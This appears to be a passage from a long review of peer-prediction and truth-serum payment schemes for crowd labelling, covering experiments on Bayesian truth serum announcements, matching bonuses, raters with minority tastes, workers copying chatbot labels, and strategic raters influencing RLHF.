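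Workers had to pass a quiz on the rules, and 79% of those who took it did. They then played 20 or 30 rounds with the same group. They could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier answers. Each worker earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. In the main experiment, 1,988 workers each played under one of five payment rules.

| Players | Reward in each round | Average if all are honest | How the games ended |
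|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.50 for matching a peer on "M&M's", $1.20 for matching on "gummy bears" | $0.91 | 46% always "M&M's", about 5% honest |
| 3 | $1.50 for any match | $0.98 | 36% always "gummy bears", under 4% honest |
| 4 | $1.50 for agreeing with exactly two of the three others, $0.80 if all four agree, $0.90 for disagreeing with all three others | $0.90 | Under 5% split three to one, none honest |
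| 4 | Up to $1.50 for agreeing with exactly two of the three others, $0.15 if all four agree | $0.50 | Under 2% unanimous, none honest |
| 1 | $0.90 for any answer | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players honest throughout |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which all three players always said "M&M's" rose from 8% to about 46%. Players had a reason to be honest if the other two were, since lying in every round would have cut their bonus from 91 cents to about 62 cents. But players in a group that always said "M&M's" earned $1.50 each.

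The second rule was ordinary output agreement. Gao and colleagues hoped that players who couldn't talk would struggle to choose between two answers that paid the same. Many groups settled on gummy bears, which made up 55% of the sweets. Players said in a survey afterwards that they had chosen the answer the others were more likely to have.

The two rules for four players followed Jurca and Faltings's idea of paying the most when all but one of the peers agree. They stopped players from settling on a single answer, but no game under either rule ended with everyone honest. Under the first rule, more than half the players used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the second, 26% of players ended up always saying "M&M's".

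A game counts as honest only if everyone in it is honest, so comparing individual players with those on fixed pay is fairer. About 15% of players were honest throughout under the first rule and 16% to 20% under the rules for four players, compared with about 67% of players on fixed pay.

Gao and colleagues caution that honesty took these players no more effort than lying. Players could see their sweet and only had to name it, whereas a rater has to read a comment before rating it. The game therefore left out shirking, the main weakness of flat pay.

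Other features of the design also make the comparison less clear. Players on fixed pay played alone and never saw anyone else's answers. The researchers ran the five treatments one after another, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check, because Mechanical Turk workers tend to expect punishment for false answers. Still, the experiment is good evidence that strangers can find a better-paid equilibrium without talking. Labelling workers would find this harder if the requester gave them a different peer for every comment and kept the other labels secret.

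### Announcing a truth-telling algorithm

In most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum, participants never see the formula. They read that researchers have developed an algorithm for detecting truth-telling, and that the people with the best scores will earn a bonus. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and points out that it would work just as well if the researchers never calculated the scores, as long as people believed the claim.

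Frank and colleagues tested such an announcement on 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers, who tossed a coin five times and earned a cent for each head they reported. About half of them read about the algorithm and learned that workers with the top third of scores would earn a 50-cent bonus. This group reported 53% heads and the control group 57%, so the announcement removed more than half of the excess over the 50% expected from honest reports. An honesty oath, which came with no bonus, removed only about a fifth of the excess in Jacquemet and colleagues' experiment.

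The formula gave these workers no reason to be honest. One worker's coin reveals nothing about another's, so workers who toss heads and workers who toss tails have the same expectations about everyone else's reports. The same report therefore has the higher expected score for both. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may alone explain the improvement, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well. The extra money doesn't seem to explain it, since raising the control group's pay to match did not make workers more honest.

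In a second experiment, 3,007 workers rolled dice and earned a cent per point. The announcement again brought their reports closer to what a fair die would produce. Some workers could also see the current score of each possible answer, but this did not significantly improve their reports of individual rolls. In a third experiment, 1,904 workers chose their own reward for completing a quiz, between 10 cents and $1. Fewer of them asked for the full dollar after the announcement, but the experiment cannot show whether their answers were more honest, because nobody knew what they thought the quiz was worth.

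Lehmann describes a study in which Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and technical terms they recognized, including some made-up ones to catch individual false answers. People who had read the announcement claimed to recognize fewer made-up items than people on flat pay. When every claim of recognition earned a small sum, flat-pay participants made more false claims, but the announcement almost eliminated this increase.

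In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec did not tell participants that honesty would pay, but showed them their scores after each answer. Participants still claimed fewer made-up items as they went along. This is the most direct evidence that people can respond to the Bayesian truth serum itself, but *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, by Schoenegger and Verheyen, reports that the sample was only 27 people.

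Two studies used real donations as a benchmark. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people giving away real earnings donated 44% of them. People who only had to say what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had read the announcement. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect among students voting on whether to donate to a public good. In a real vote, 40% voted to donate, compared with 81% in a hypothetical one. The announcement lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, and telling students that people tend to give respectable answers worked equally well.

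John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. Because the respondents were anonymous, their bonuses went to charity. Those who read that the Bayesian truth serum rewards truthful answers admitted to slightly more of the practices than the control group. Their answers were probably more honest, since people have little reason to confess falsely. But the scheme rewards honesty only if other people are honest too, and Lehmann notes that the survey included a question about how many colleagues who had engaged in a practice would deny it.

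Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) instead measured how accurately workers classified a website's content under different incentives. Lehmann reports that workers who read the announcement were more accurate than workers paid by a proper scoring rule, which depends on the correct answers. This is surprising if workers respond to the details of a payment formula, but less so if they respond to the feeling that someone is checking.

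### Two registered reports on opinions

Two later studies tested the announcement on opinions. Both were registered reports, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. This makes it harder for researchers to pick an analysis for its striking result.

In the first, Schoenegger and Verheyen tried to repeat a result of Schoenegger's, who had found that the announcement changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as torture and free will. They put the same seven questions to 706 people in the United Kingdom, slightly more than the 700 they had planned. (Lehmann says the two studies used different questions, but the only change was to the answer scale of one of them.) Everyone received £1.15. The researchers assigned people at random to four groups:

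- The control group received no bonus.
- The truth-serum group read the announcement, and the top third of scores earned another £1.
- A third group could earn the same bonus for "quality" answers, with no mention of truth-telling.
- A fourth group received no bonus, but predicted other people's answers to each question while answering it.

The truth-serum and control groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions, though one came very close, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007. The average difference, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.087, compared with 0.117 in the original study. A value of 0.1 counts as small. Schoenegger and Verheyen call this a failure to replicate but do not rule out an effect smaller than 0.1. Even a clear difference would not have shown which answers were more honest.

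In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) chose statements that people might be ashamed to agree with, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected more agreement if people became more honest. The 877 participants, from six English-speaking countries, each earned a total of £1 for rating ten statements in two sessions. Two of the three groups also read the announcement, and those who scored in the top half in a session earned another 50p. The researchers paid one of these groups its first bonus before the second session, to show doubters that the bonus was real.

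The announcement lowered scores, although Neville and Williams had predicted it would raise them. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more agreement, the control group averaged 25.0 and the two truth-serum groups averaged 23.1 and 22.9. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation, and paying a bonus early made no difference. Because they had registered a test only for an increase, Neville and Williams could not formally count the decrease as a finding, but a supplementary analysis gave strong evidence of a real difference.

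One possible reason is that people who believed an algorithm was judging their answers tried harder to look good. Another is that Neville and Williams misjudged which answers were respectable. They suggest that a young, educated sample may not be embarrassed to say that younger people are usually more productive at work. In that case, people may have disagreed more often after the announcement because they had thought about the question.

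The answers to individual statements are inconclusive. The distribution of answers changed significantly for only four of the ten statements, two about older people and two about whether men face discrimination. For three of these, answers shifted towards the one the researchers considered more respectable, and for the fourth they shifted away from it. Answers to the bluntest statements, about inferior groups, did not change significantly. If the announcement had made people more anxious to look good, these answers should have been among the most likely to change, unless too few people agreed with the statements to begin with.

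### Paying for matching answers

A bonus for matching another worker is easier to explain than the Bayesian truth serum. In an experiment by Huang and Fu (2013), workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words. A bonus for matching a random peer improved their accuracy more than a bonus for matching a known answer did.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested whether peer truth serum can help when many workers share the same wrong expectation. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Before counting, some workers read that such images contained 60 devices on average, others read that the average was 34, and the rest received no hint.

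Under flat pay, workers earned 5 cents. The other rules paid 1 cent plus a bonus, which the researchers set so that expected pay would be about the same. With the ordinary matching bonus, workers earned 4 cents if their count was within one of a peer's. With the peer truth serum, they earned 6 cents for such a match, but only 1 cent if the matching count was close to the average in the hint. The table shows how far the workers' average count was from 34.

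| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Matching bonus | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | Not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

After the misleading hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 85% compared with flat pay, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Its advantage over the ordinary matching bonus was less certain (p = 0.06). When the hint was correct, the peer truth serum paid less for the correct answer, but workers were still about as accurate as under flat pay.

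These figures may exaggerate the benefit. Faltings and colleagues ran the treatments at different times, and when they repeated the flat-pay treatment at 1 cent instead of 5, the error after the misleading hint was only 2.84. Changing the flat fee, or the workers it attracted, reduced the error by more than half as much as the peer truth serum did. The payment rule also gave workers a clue, because someone who sees that answers near 60 pay badly may conclude that 60 is wrong. Since the photograph had a correct count, the experiment measured accuracy, not whether workers honestly reported what they saw.

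Kamble and colleagues tested their similar scheme, which pays more for a match on a less popular answer, on Mechanical Turk workers. They reported that workers behaved more truthfully than under existing schemes (p = 0.02). If the schemes worked equally well, a difference at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 50 experiments.

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tested the version that takes each answer's frequency from the batch on students who marked each other's quizzes in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL. The students had the correct solutions, so their marks could be right or wrong. Each of the three groups earned course points under a fixed reward, a matching bonus and the peer truth serum in turn, so that differences in ability between the groups would not favour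 one scheme. Lehmann describes the improvement as slight but significant, and says the same of a 2023 study by Timko and co-authors, in which crowd workers answered questions about themselves.

### A bet that participants could understand

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) explained their payments in full and never hinted that honesty would pay. In their scheme, peer betting, people bet on one another's answers, much as in a Bayesian market. As Lehmann describes the experiment, participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the "true" one. Before answering, they could draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. The number of draws therefore showed how much effort they were willing to make, which the candy game couldn't measure.

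People betting on the correct answer did the most extra tasks. Those betting on their peers' answers did fewer, but still significantly more than people on flat pay. Participants who made more effort were more accurate. This is some of the best evidence that payments based only on other people's answers can reduce shirking, although drawing marbles for one puzzle is much less tedious than reading hundreds of comments.

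In a second study, Baillon and co-authors asked people whether they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease. Peer betting increased admissions by 10%, but participants said they understood the task less well. A 2025 study by Baillon, Tereick and Wang found that a Bayesian market did not make people more truthful than flat pay did. Because the two schemes are so similar, Lehmann calls for more research to explain why the results differ.

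Karger and co-authors (2021) also found a benefit from a rule that is easy to state. They told some of their 1,284 participants that they would earn the most by predicting what a group of highly skilled forecasters had predicted. These participants forecast more accurately than people on flat pay, and about as accurately as people paid according to the actual outcomes. They probably assumed that the skilled forecasters would be close to the truth, so the best way to match them was to think carefully about the question. Raters have less reason to assume that a random peer's opinion of a comment is close to the truth.

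### Why the results disagree

Telling workers that honesty pays can only work if they believe it, and the wording may confuse them. Faltings and colleagues used the same text as Shaw, Horton and Chen, but their workers became much less accurate rather than more. The share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%, and the share who thought the instructions were clear fell from 95% to 78%. The confusion probably outweighed the benefit of the incentive.

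Another suggestion is that predicting other people's answers makes participants reconsider their own. In Schoenegger and Verheyen's study, people who made predictions while answering, with no bonus, differed from the control group on one question out of seven. But that comparison ignored chance variation in the control group's answers. In tests that allowed for chance variation in both groups being compared, no two of the four groups differed significantly. Predictions also can't explain Neville and Williams's result, because their control group made predictions too.

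Participants may also doubt that researchers will pay the bonus. If so, paying some of it early should have helped, but it made no difference in Neville and Williams's study. This result is inconclusive, because participants had to wait about two days for the early bonus and may not have understood it. Only 76% of that group correctly remembered what share of participants would earn a bonus, compared with 96% of the other truth-serum group. Most people may also have trusted the researchers from the start.

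The announcement may work mainly when people are tempted to give a particular answer they know is false, such as reporting heads after tossing tails or claiming to recognize an unfamiliar name to earn money. People answering a philosophical question usually have little reason to lie, so there is less dishonesty to remove. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) likewise found that the announcement made no difference to answers about health, well-being and language skills, although it made people slightly less likely to keep an answer that was already selected.

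Raters on flat pay also have little reason to lie about whether a comment offends them, but they have a reason not to read it, so the marble experiment is more relevant to them than the coin tosses. An agreement bonus gives raters a reason to lie, but a requester can remove that reason by dropping the bonus.

The schemes in earlier sections reward every increase in a worker's score, but most of these experiments paid a fixed bonus to the top third or half. Lehmann warns that this distorts the incentives. Someone who expects to finish just below the cutoff may do better with a risky answer that usually scores badly but occasionally scores very well. Few participants understood the scoring well enough to try this, but workers would have time to learn if a requester used the same contest every week.

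### Lehmann's review

After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence that they make people more honest is limited and generally weak, and does not yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The main reason is that the schemes are complex. Theorists have kept adding stronger guarantees, which usually make the payments harder to explain. Researchers then test the effect of an announcement instead of the scheme itself, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether the scheme works.

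Lehmann is more positive about the announcement itself, saying that it robustly improves the accuracy of people's answers. This now looks too generous. Lehmann's review dates from May 2025, two months before Neville and Williams published their result, and already included the failed replication by Schoenegger and Verheyen. The announcement has reduced lying about coins, dice and made-up names, but there is no good evidence that it makes people more honest about their opinions.

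Lehmann's concern that the announcement may be untrue applies to at least one study, in which respondents would not have earned the most by being honest. Losing workers' trust as a result would matter more to a company that depends on the same workers every day than to researchers running a single survey.

Lehmann argues that researchers should compare new schemes with flat pay, which often works well, and should test whether raters behave the same way under two correct explanations of the same scheme. In the running example, they might not. A requester could accurately tell raters that, at current rates, matching a peer on "offensive" pays four times as much as matching on "fine". Some raters might then call every comment offensive, even though this would earn them 1 point a comment among honest peers, compared with 1.25 for honesty. The requester could instead say that a match pays more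 when fewer people have used the label, which is also accurate and gives raters less reason to think the requester wants them to answer "offensive".

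## When raters differ in taste, follow the same cue or use the same chatbot

Multi-task schemes pay raters for agreeing more often than chance would predict. Such agreement is a good sign of honest reading only if people who read the same comment tend to react alike and people who skip the reading have no other shared basis for their labels. But honest raters may have tastes that few others share, and careless raters may all judge comments by length or paste them into the same chatbot.

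### Minority tastes

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule takes the rate at which two raters agree on the same comment and subtracts the rate at which they agree on different comments. If a rater's honest reactions are independent of everyone else's, the two rates are equal and the score averages zero, as it does for someone who clicks without reading. With only one label per comment from each worker, no rule can distinguish this rater from someone who picks labels at random in the same proportions. Showing the rater some comments twice could reveal the difference, because a person whose tastes are stable will usually repeat their answers, even if nobody else shares those tastes.

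Raters who are merely harder to offend also earn less, as they do under Goel and Faltings's scheme. When scored against average peers, a rater who takes offence at 10% of contested comments gets 0.02 per comment, a quarter of what an equally careful average rater gets.

Now suppose that 10% of raters belong to a minority with its own sense of what is offensive. They use each label half the time, and their reactions are independent of the majority's. Two of them agree about the same comment 58% of the time, compared with 50% for different comments, so their excess agreement is 0.08, the same as the majority's. But with randomly chosen peers, a minority rater is compared with another member only 10% of the time and earns nothing on average from the other comparisons:

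minority rater's average score = 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008

majority rater's average score = 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072

If the time a rater spends reading a comment is worth 4.3 cents, as before, a point must be worth about 60 cents to cover the majority's effort. A batch of 100 comments then earns a majority rater $4.33 on average and a minority rater 48 cents. By chance, the minority rater's score for the batch would fall below zero about four times in ten. Raising the value of a point to $5.42 would cover the minority's effort, but majority raters would then earn $39 a batch.

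Minority raters who notice this may leave. If half of them do, the rest make up about 5% of the crowd and their average score falls to 0.004, so each departure gives the others more reason to go. Those who stay have a reason to imitate the majority. A minority rater who can recognise the comments that divide the majority and calls exactly those offensive would average 0.18, more than 20 times the honest score. If the whole minority left, agreement between randomly chosen raters would rise from 71% to 76%, and the requester might mistake this for an improvement. A fixed fee on top of the bonus would keep more of the minority, but it would also attract shirkers.

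### Grouping raters who label alike

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) adapts Correlated Agreement to raters who label differently. The original scheme uses one table for everybody to decide which pairs of labels count as agreeing. Raters who differ would need a separate table for each pair of people, and 1,000 raters form almost 500,000 pairs. The requester therefore sorts raters into groups that label similarly and estimates one table for each pair of groups, including each group paired with itself, so ten groups need only 55 tables.

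In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, four raters fall into two camps. Raters in the same camp tend to agree, and raters in different camps tend to give opposite labels. If the requester rewarded everyone for matching, an honest rater would average −0.03. With a separate scoring table for each pair of camps, opposite labels from opposite camps count as agreement, and the average rises to 0.23. Agarwal and colleagues expect Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to handle most realistic differences when there are only two labels, so their own scheme matters more when there are more than two.

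It doesn't help the minority in the calculation above, however. Because that group's reactions are independent of the majority's, a member scored against a majority rater can't average above zero, whichever label pairs are chosen, and the minority's average stays at 0.008. Choosing peers only from a rater's own group would raise it to 0.08. But the guarantee requires that every other rater be equally likely to be chosen as the peer, so that raters who expect to meet each other can't profit from a shared plan. Workers who all use the same chatbot would also form a group, and they would agree with each other more than members of any honest group would.

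The scheme also needs raters to label many of the same items. Either all raters label the same random set, or each shares enough items with two reference raters who label the whole set. The number of labels needed to form the groups grows in proportion to the number of raters and to the square of the number of options, so a five-point scale needs about six times as many labels as a yes-or-no question.

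Agarwal and colleagues tested the grouping on eight existing datasets, covering tasks such as identifying dog breeds and judging the sentiment of tweets. With 15 groups per 100 workers, the grouping was imperfect, but an average worker could gain less than 20% of expected pay by exploiting this and misreporting. That figure excludes errors in estimating the tables, and the researchers did not test the payments on people.

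### Mixing different kinds of task

Comments can differ as much as raters do. Suppose half of a batch comes from heated threads, where raters find 50% of comments offensive, and half from mild threads, where they find 10% offensive. Overall, 30% of honest labels are "offensive" and 70% are "fine". A rater who sees nothing wrong with a comment in a heated thread expects a peer to agree 58% of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, "fine" then earns 0.58 − 0.70 = −0.12 and "offensive" earns 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, so the rater does better by calling the comment offensive.

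A requester with plenty of comments of each kind can prevent this by comparing heated threads only with each other. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) deals with a case where that is impractical. Users of a mapping platform answered questions about local businesses, such as whether a restaurant was noisy or served wine. Each of the roughly 20,885 combinations of question, type of business and region had its own pattern of answers.

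Their scheme still deducts a point for agreement on other questions, but it adjusts what counts as agreement. For a question b, a pair of answers i and j counts if

P_b(i, j) − average of P_s(i) P_t(j)

is positive, where the average runs over all pairs of different questions s and t that the requester might use for the deduction. In an example with three questions, ordinary Correlated Agreement gave honest workers an average of −0.08 and gave 0.15 to a worker who always chose the same answer. With the adjustment, no strategy pays more than honesty, and in simulations based on the platform's data the incentives were much better than under other schemes.

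The requester has to learn the pattern of answers for every kind of question, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many workers per question. Mandal and colleagues also assume that workers treat all questions alike. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a rater who reads only thread titles and calls everything in heated threads offensive and everything else fine.

### Impressions finer than the labels

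Even raters with the same tastes can have trouble fitting an impression into one of two labels. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, treat an impression as a number, the sum of a part that all raters share and a part specific to each rater. Both parts follow a standard bell curve centred on zero. The requester announces a threshold and asks raters to answer "offensive" if their impression is above it.

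Output agreement works when the line between "fine" and "offensive" is at zero, but not when it is at 0.1. A rater whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer is above the line, so answering "fine" pays better. Once such raters switch, the effective line is a little higher, and raters just above it have the same reason to switch. The line keeps rising until everyone answers "fine". If it starts below zero, everyone eventually answers "offensive". An analysis with only two possible impressions does not reveal this problem, because with the line at 0.1, an honest rater above it agrees with a peer 64% of the time and one below it 69% of the time.

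Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this slide into blind agreement, but the line still drifts to zero wherever the requester puts it, and raters end up calling half of all comments offensive. Suppose the requester wants raters to flag only the worst 20%. A rater right at that line expects 31% of peers to call the comment offensive. That is well above the overall rate of 20%, so "offensive" pays better even for comments somewhat below the line. A rater maximizes pay by calling 41% of comments offensive, and as others follow, the share rises towards 50%. Robust BTS and Kong's determinant scheme have the same result in this model. If the bell curve is lopsided, the line settles elsewhere, but the requester still can't choose where.

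Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for three labels, such as low, medium and high, scoring them with Correlated Agreement, and then converting them to two. This gives the requester more stable dividing lines between labels to choose from, but the proposal is still theoretical. In *Truthful Information Elicitation from Hybrid Crowds*, Han, Ruan and colleagues (2021) consider crowds in which some people have finer impressions than others. For example, an expert might state a 70% chance of sun while a layperson says only that sun is likely. The payment scheme gives each person a reason to answer in the form that fits their impression, but it assumes everyone knows how both groups' impressions relate to the truth.

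### Agreeing on something easier

A worker who has not read a comment can still see how long it is. Suppose half of the comments in the running example are long, length has nothing to do with offence, and all raters label the long comments offensive and the short ones not. They agree about every comment, and their labels on different comments match half the time, so each scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than six times the 0.08 they would score by answering honestly. If one rater starts to read and answer honestly, that rater's score falls to zero. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof that no equilibrium pays more than honesty does not cover this case, because it assumes that workers know nothing about a task except what their effort reveals.

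*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, shows that this problem affects every scheme that uses only workers' reports and doesn't require knowing how their signals are distributed. Of any two kinds of information that such a scheme could get workers to report honestly, such as an essay's quality and its length, one pays at least as well as the other. If that one takes no effort to observe and the other does, all the workers are better off reporting the one that takes no effort. The scheme can't rule this out, because it can't detect which kind of information the reports contain.

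The requester could compare some labels with a trusted person's. Suppose a point is worth $5, and an honest member of staff labels some of the comments and serves as the peer for those. On a checked comment, an honest rater averages 40 cents and a rater who goes by length averages nothing. If unchecked comments earn a flat fee, checking 11% of all comments is enough to cover the 4.3 cents of reading time, whatever the other raters do. If the requester instead scores unchecked comments against other workers' labels, raters who all go by length earn $2.50 on each of those. Honesty then pays the group more only if the requester checks at least about 86% of comments.

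Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction to spot checks never reduces the amount of checking needed, and may increase it, for all the schemes of this kind they knew of. Their standard is demanding because honesty must be at least as good for everyone as any other equilibrium. They also count only the amount of checking and treat the rewards as free, which suits grades or badges better than wages. They assume that a worker who expects a check would rather make the effort than follow the cue.

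*Spot Check Equivalence* disputes the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures the least a requester can pay to sustain a given level of effort when pay can't be negative and workers earn more for each colleague they outscore. In one set of simulations, output agreement and the peer truth serum were as effective at motivating workers as spot-checking more than 60% of tasks, and Correlated Agreement was slightly less effective than spot-checking half. Kong's determinant scheme performed poorly because its scores were noisy. But the simulated workers who made less effort gave more random answers. They had no shared cue to follow, so the simulations don't address the objection about length.

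### Paying for more than the cue

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, accept the objection and try to design a scheme that avoids the problem. They assume that people who know more can also predict what less careful people will say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the American state closest to Africa. Someone who knows the answer is Maine can usually foresee that mistake, and may repeat it under ordinary peer prediction.

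They also describe graders who can judge an essay by its quality, its writing or its length. A good essay has an 80% chance of being well written. We can use their figures to calculate how much graders would earn for each kind of judgement under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

| What graders judge | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
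| Writing | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Length | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking graders for their own verdict and, optionally, for the verdict that someone who looked only at the grammar would give. The requester can then pay extra for agreement that the easier judgement, about grammar, doesn't explain. Among equally well-written essays, graders' opinions of the writing agree no more often than chance predicts, but their opinions of quality still agree about 5 percentage points more often than chance. The requester must either know in advance which judgements are harder or have enough tasks to learn this from the data.

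The example also shows that spot checks would fail when the easier judgment is the more accurate one. A grader's opinion of the writing matches the essay's true quality 74% of the time, but an opinion of its quality, which takes more work to form, matches only 70% of the time, so a grader who expected a check would do better to judge the writing.

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar model for written reviews, in which a reviewer who makes little effort may learn only what a synopsis contains. A requester who has the synopsis doesn't need to ask anyone to predict the low-effort answer.

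### Subtracting what a chatbot would say

The same is true when the lazy answer comes from a chatbot, since the requester can ask one too. Suppose a chatbot labels 40% of the contested comments in the running example "offensive" and everything else "fine", and several workers paste in its answers. Any two of these workers always agree, so each scores 0.32 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule when compared with the other. Even when compared with an honest peer, each scores 0.08, the same as an honest rater.

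Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt Correlated Agreement so that copying earns little. The requester first gets a chatbot to label the items and sorts them by its label. Within each group, the requester calculates

Δ(i, j | k) = P(i, j | k) − P(i | k) P(j | k)

where k is the chatbot's label and i and j are the labels of two workers. Pairs with a positive value count as agreeing. Scoring then works as in Correlated Agreement, except that the deduction is for agreement on two different items with the same chatbot label. The requester averages these scores within each group and then combines the groups according to their size.

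In the running example, workers who copy the requester's chatbot give the same label to every comment in a group, so they score zero. Honest raters also score zero on the comments the chatbot called offensive, because all of those are contested, and one rater's reaction to a contested comment gives no further information about another's. They score 0.075 on the comments it called fine, which are a mixture of plain and contested. Their overall average is 0.06, three-quarters of their earlier score.

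Honest raters would score lower if the chatbot were better. If it flagged every contested comment and no plain ones, they would also score zero, even though the requester could learn only from their labels that 40% of people object to the contested comments.

#### What the method assumes

Answers from two chatbots, or from one chatbot asked twice, rarely match perfectly, so the requester's labels may not account for everything that cheaters have in common. Zhang and colleagues need two strong assumptions to protect against every kind of cheating. The first is that a cheater's chatbot label adds almost no information about the underlying answer once the requester knows its own chatbot's label. The second is that two cheaters' labels are nearly unrelated once the requester also knows the underlying answer.

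A weaker assumption is enough if workers use only what the researchers call naive strategies, which means answering some items honestly and the rest at random or by copying. The assumption is that, among items with the same label from the requester's chatbot, two honest workers' answers share more information than two cheaters' answers do, and more than a cheater's and an honest worker's do. Naive strategies don't include reading an item and then combining one's own opinion with the chatbot's. The researchers consider such strategies complex and impractical, but it seems plausible that a worker would read a comment, hesitate and defer to the chatbot.

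The researchers checked the assumptions on two sets of human labels. Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social-media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and Prolific workers had made 10,461 comparisons between AI responses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, labelled the same items several times. The strong assumptions failed because even separate answers from one model had more in common than the requester's copy could explain. The weaker assumption generally held when the requester and the cheaters used the same model. On the comparisons, GPT-4's labels had more in common with a human's than two experts' labels had with each other, but after the researchers accounted for another set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels had more in common.

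#### How well it finds cheaters

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time. Each kind made up at most a fifth of the workers. The table shows the chance that a real worker scored higher than a cheater, where 0.50 would be no better than guessing. The figures in brackets are each method's 10th percentile across trials.

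| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated Agreement | Adjusted for GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Better AI response | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The adjustment made little difference for the social-media comments but a large difference for comparisons of AI responses, where ordinary Correlated Agreement sometimes ranked cheaters above real workers. Even when the requester had chatbot labels for only half the items, the method beat ordinary Correlated Agreement in almost every case. When all the cheaters answer at random or favour the common label, older statistical methods often work better.

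These results are for cheaters who copied the same model the requester used. A real requester would have to guess which chatbot its workers prefer, and many workers may use different ones. The models in the study are also much weaker than current ones, which may predict human labels better and so may reduce what honest workers can earn. Since nobody was paid based on these scores, the study can't show whether paying this way would discourage workers from using chatbots.

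Some of the real workers scored lower than the average cheater. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may also have been cheating, or may have had unusually difficult items. Another possibility is that they had minority tastes, because a rater whose honest reactions are independent of everyone else's still averages zero after the adjustment. Showing these workers the same items twice could clear them of clicking at random, but not of using a chatbot, which would also tend to repeat its answers.

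## Raters who misreport to change what a model learns

Some raters care less about their pay than about what a model learns from their labels. Someone who labels political comments for a chatbot company might want the chatbot to be stricter with one party's supporters than with the other's. That rater has a reason to lie even if the pay is the same whatever they report, and reading the comments carefully only helps them choose which ones to mislabel.

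### From labels to a trained model

When developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they also stop it from moving too far from its original behaviour. After ideal training, the model chooses between two responses with odds of

new odds = original odds × exp(β × difference in score)

where β is larger if the developer lets the scores count for more. Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and their scores differ by 0.3. With β at 1, the model picks the better-scored one 57% of the time. With β at 10, it does so 95% of the time. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, this step can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model, so a rater who moves a score slightly may change the chatbot's behaviour a lot.

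### Moving an average

Suppose three raters think an answer deserves 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the final rating to be as close as possible to their own. If the final rating is the average, the rater who thinks the answer deserves 8 can pull it up by answering 10. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) describes this temptation to exaggerate.

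| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 (all honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 5, 10 | 5.67 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 8 | 4.33 | 5 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 |

One rater's misreport can give another rater a reason to misreport. If only the rater at 8 exaggerates, the rater at 5 can bring the mean back to 5 by answering 3.

Using the median removes the incentive to misreport. The rater whose honest answer is 8 can change the median only by answering below 5, which moves it further from 8, and the rater whose honest answer is 5 already has the result they want.

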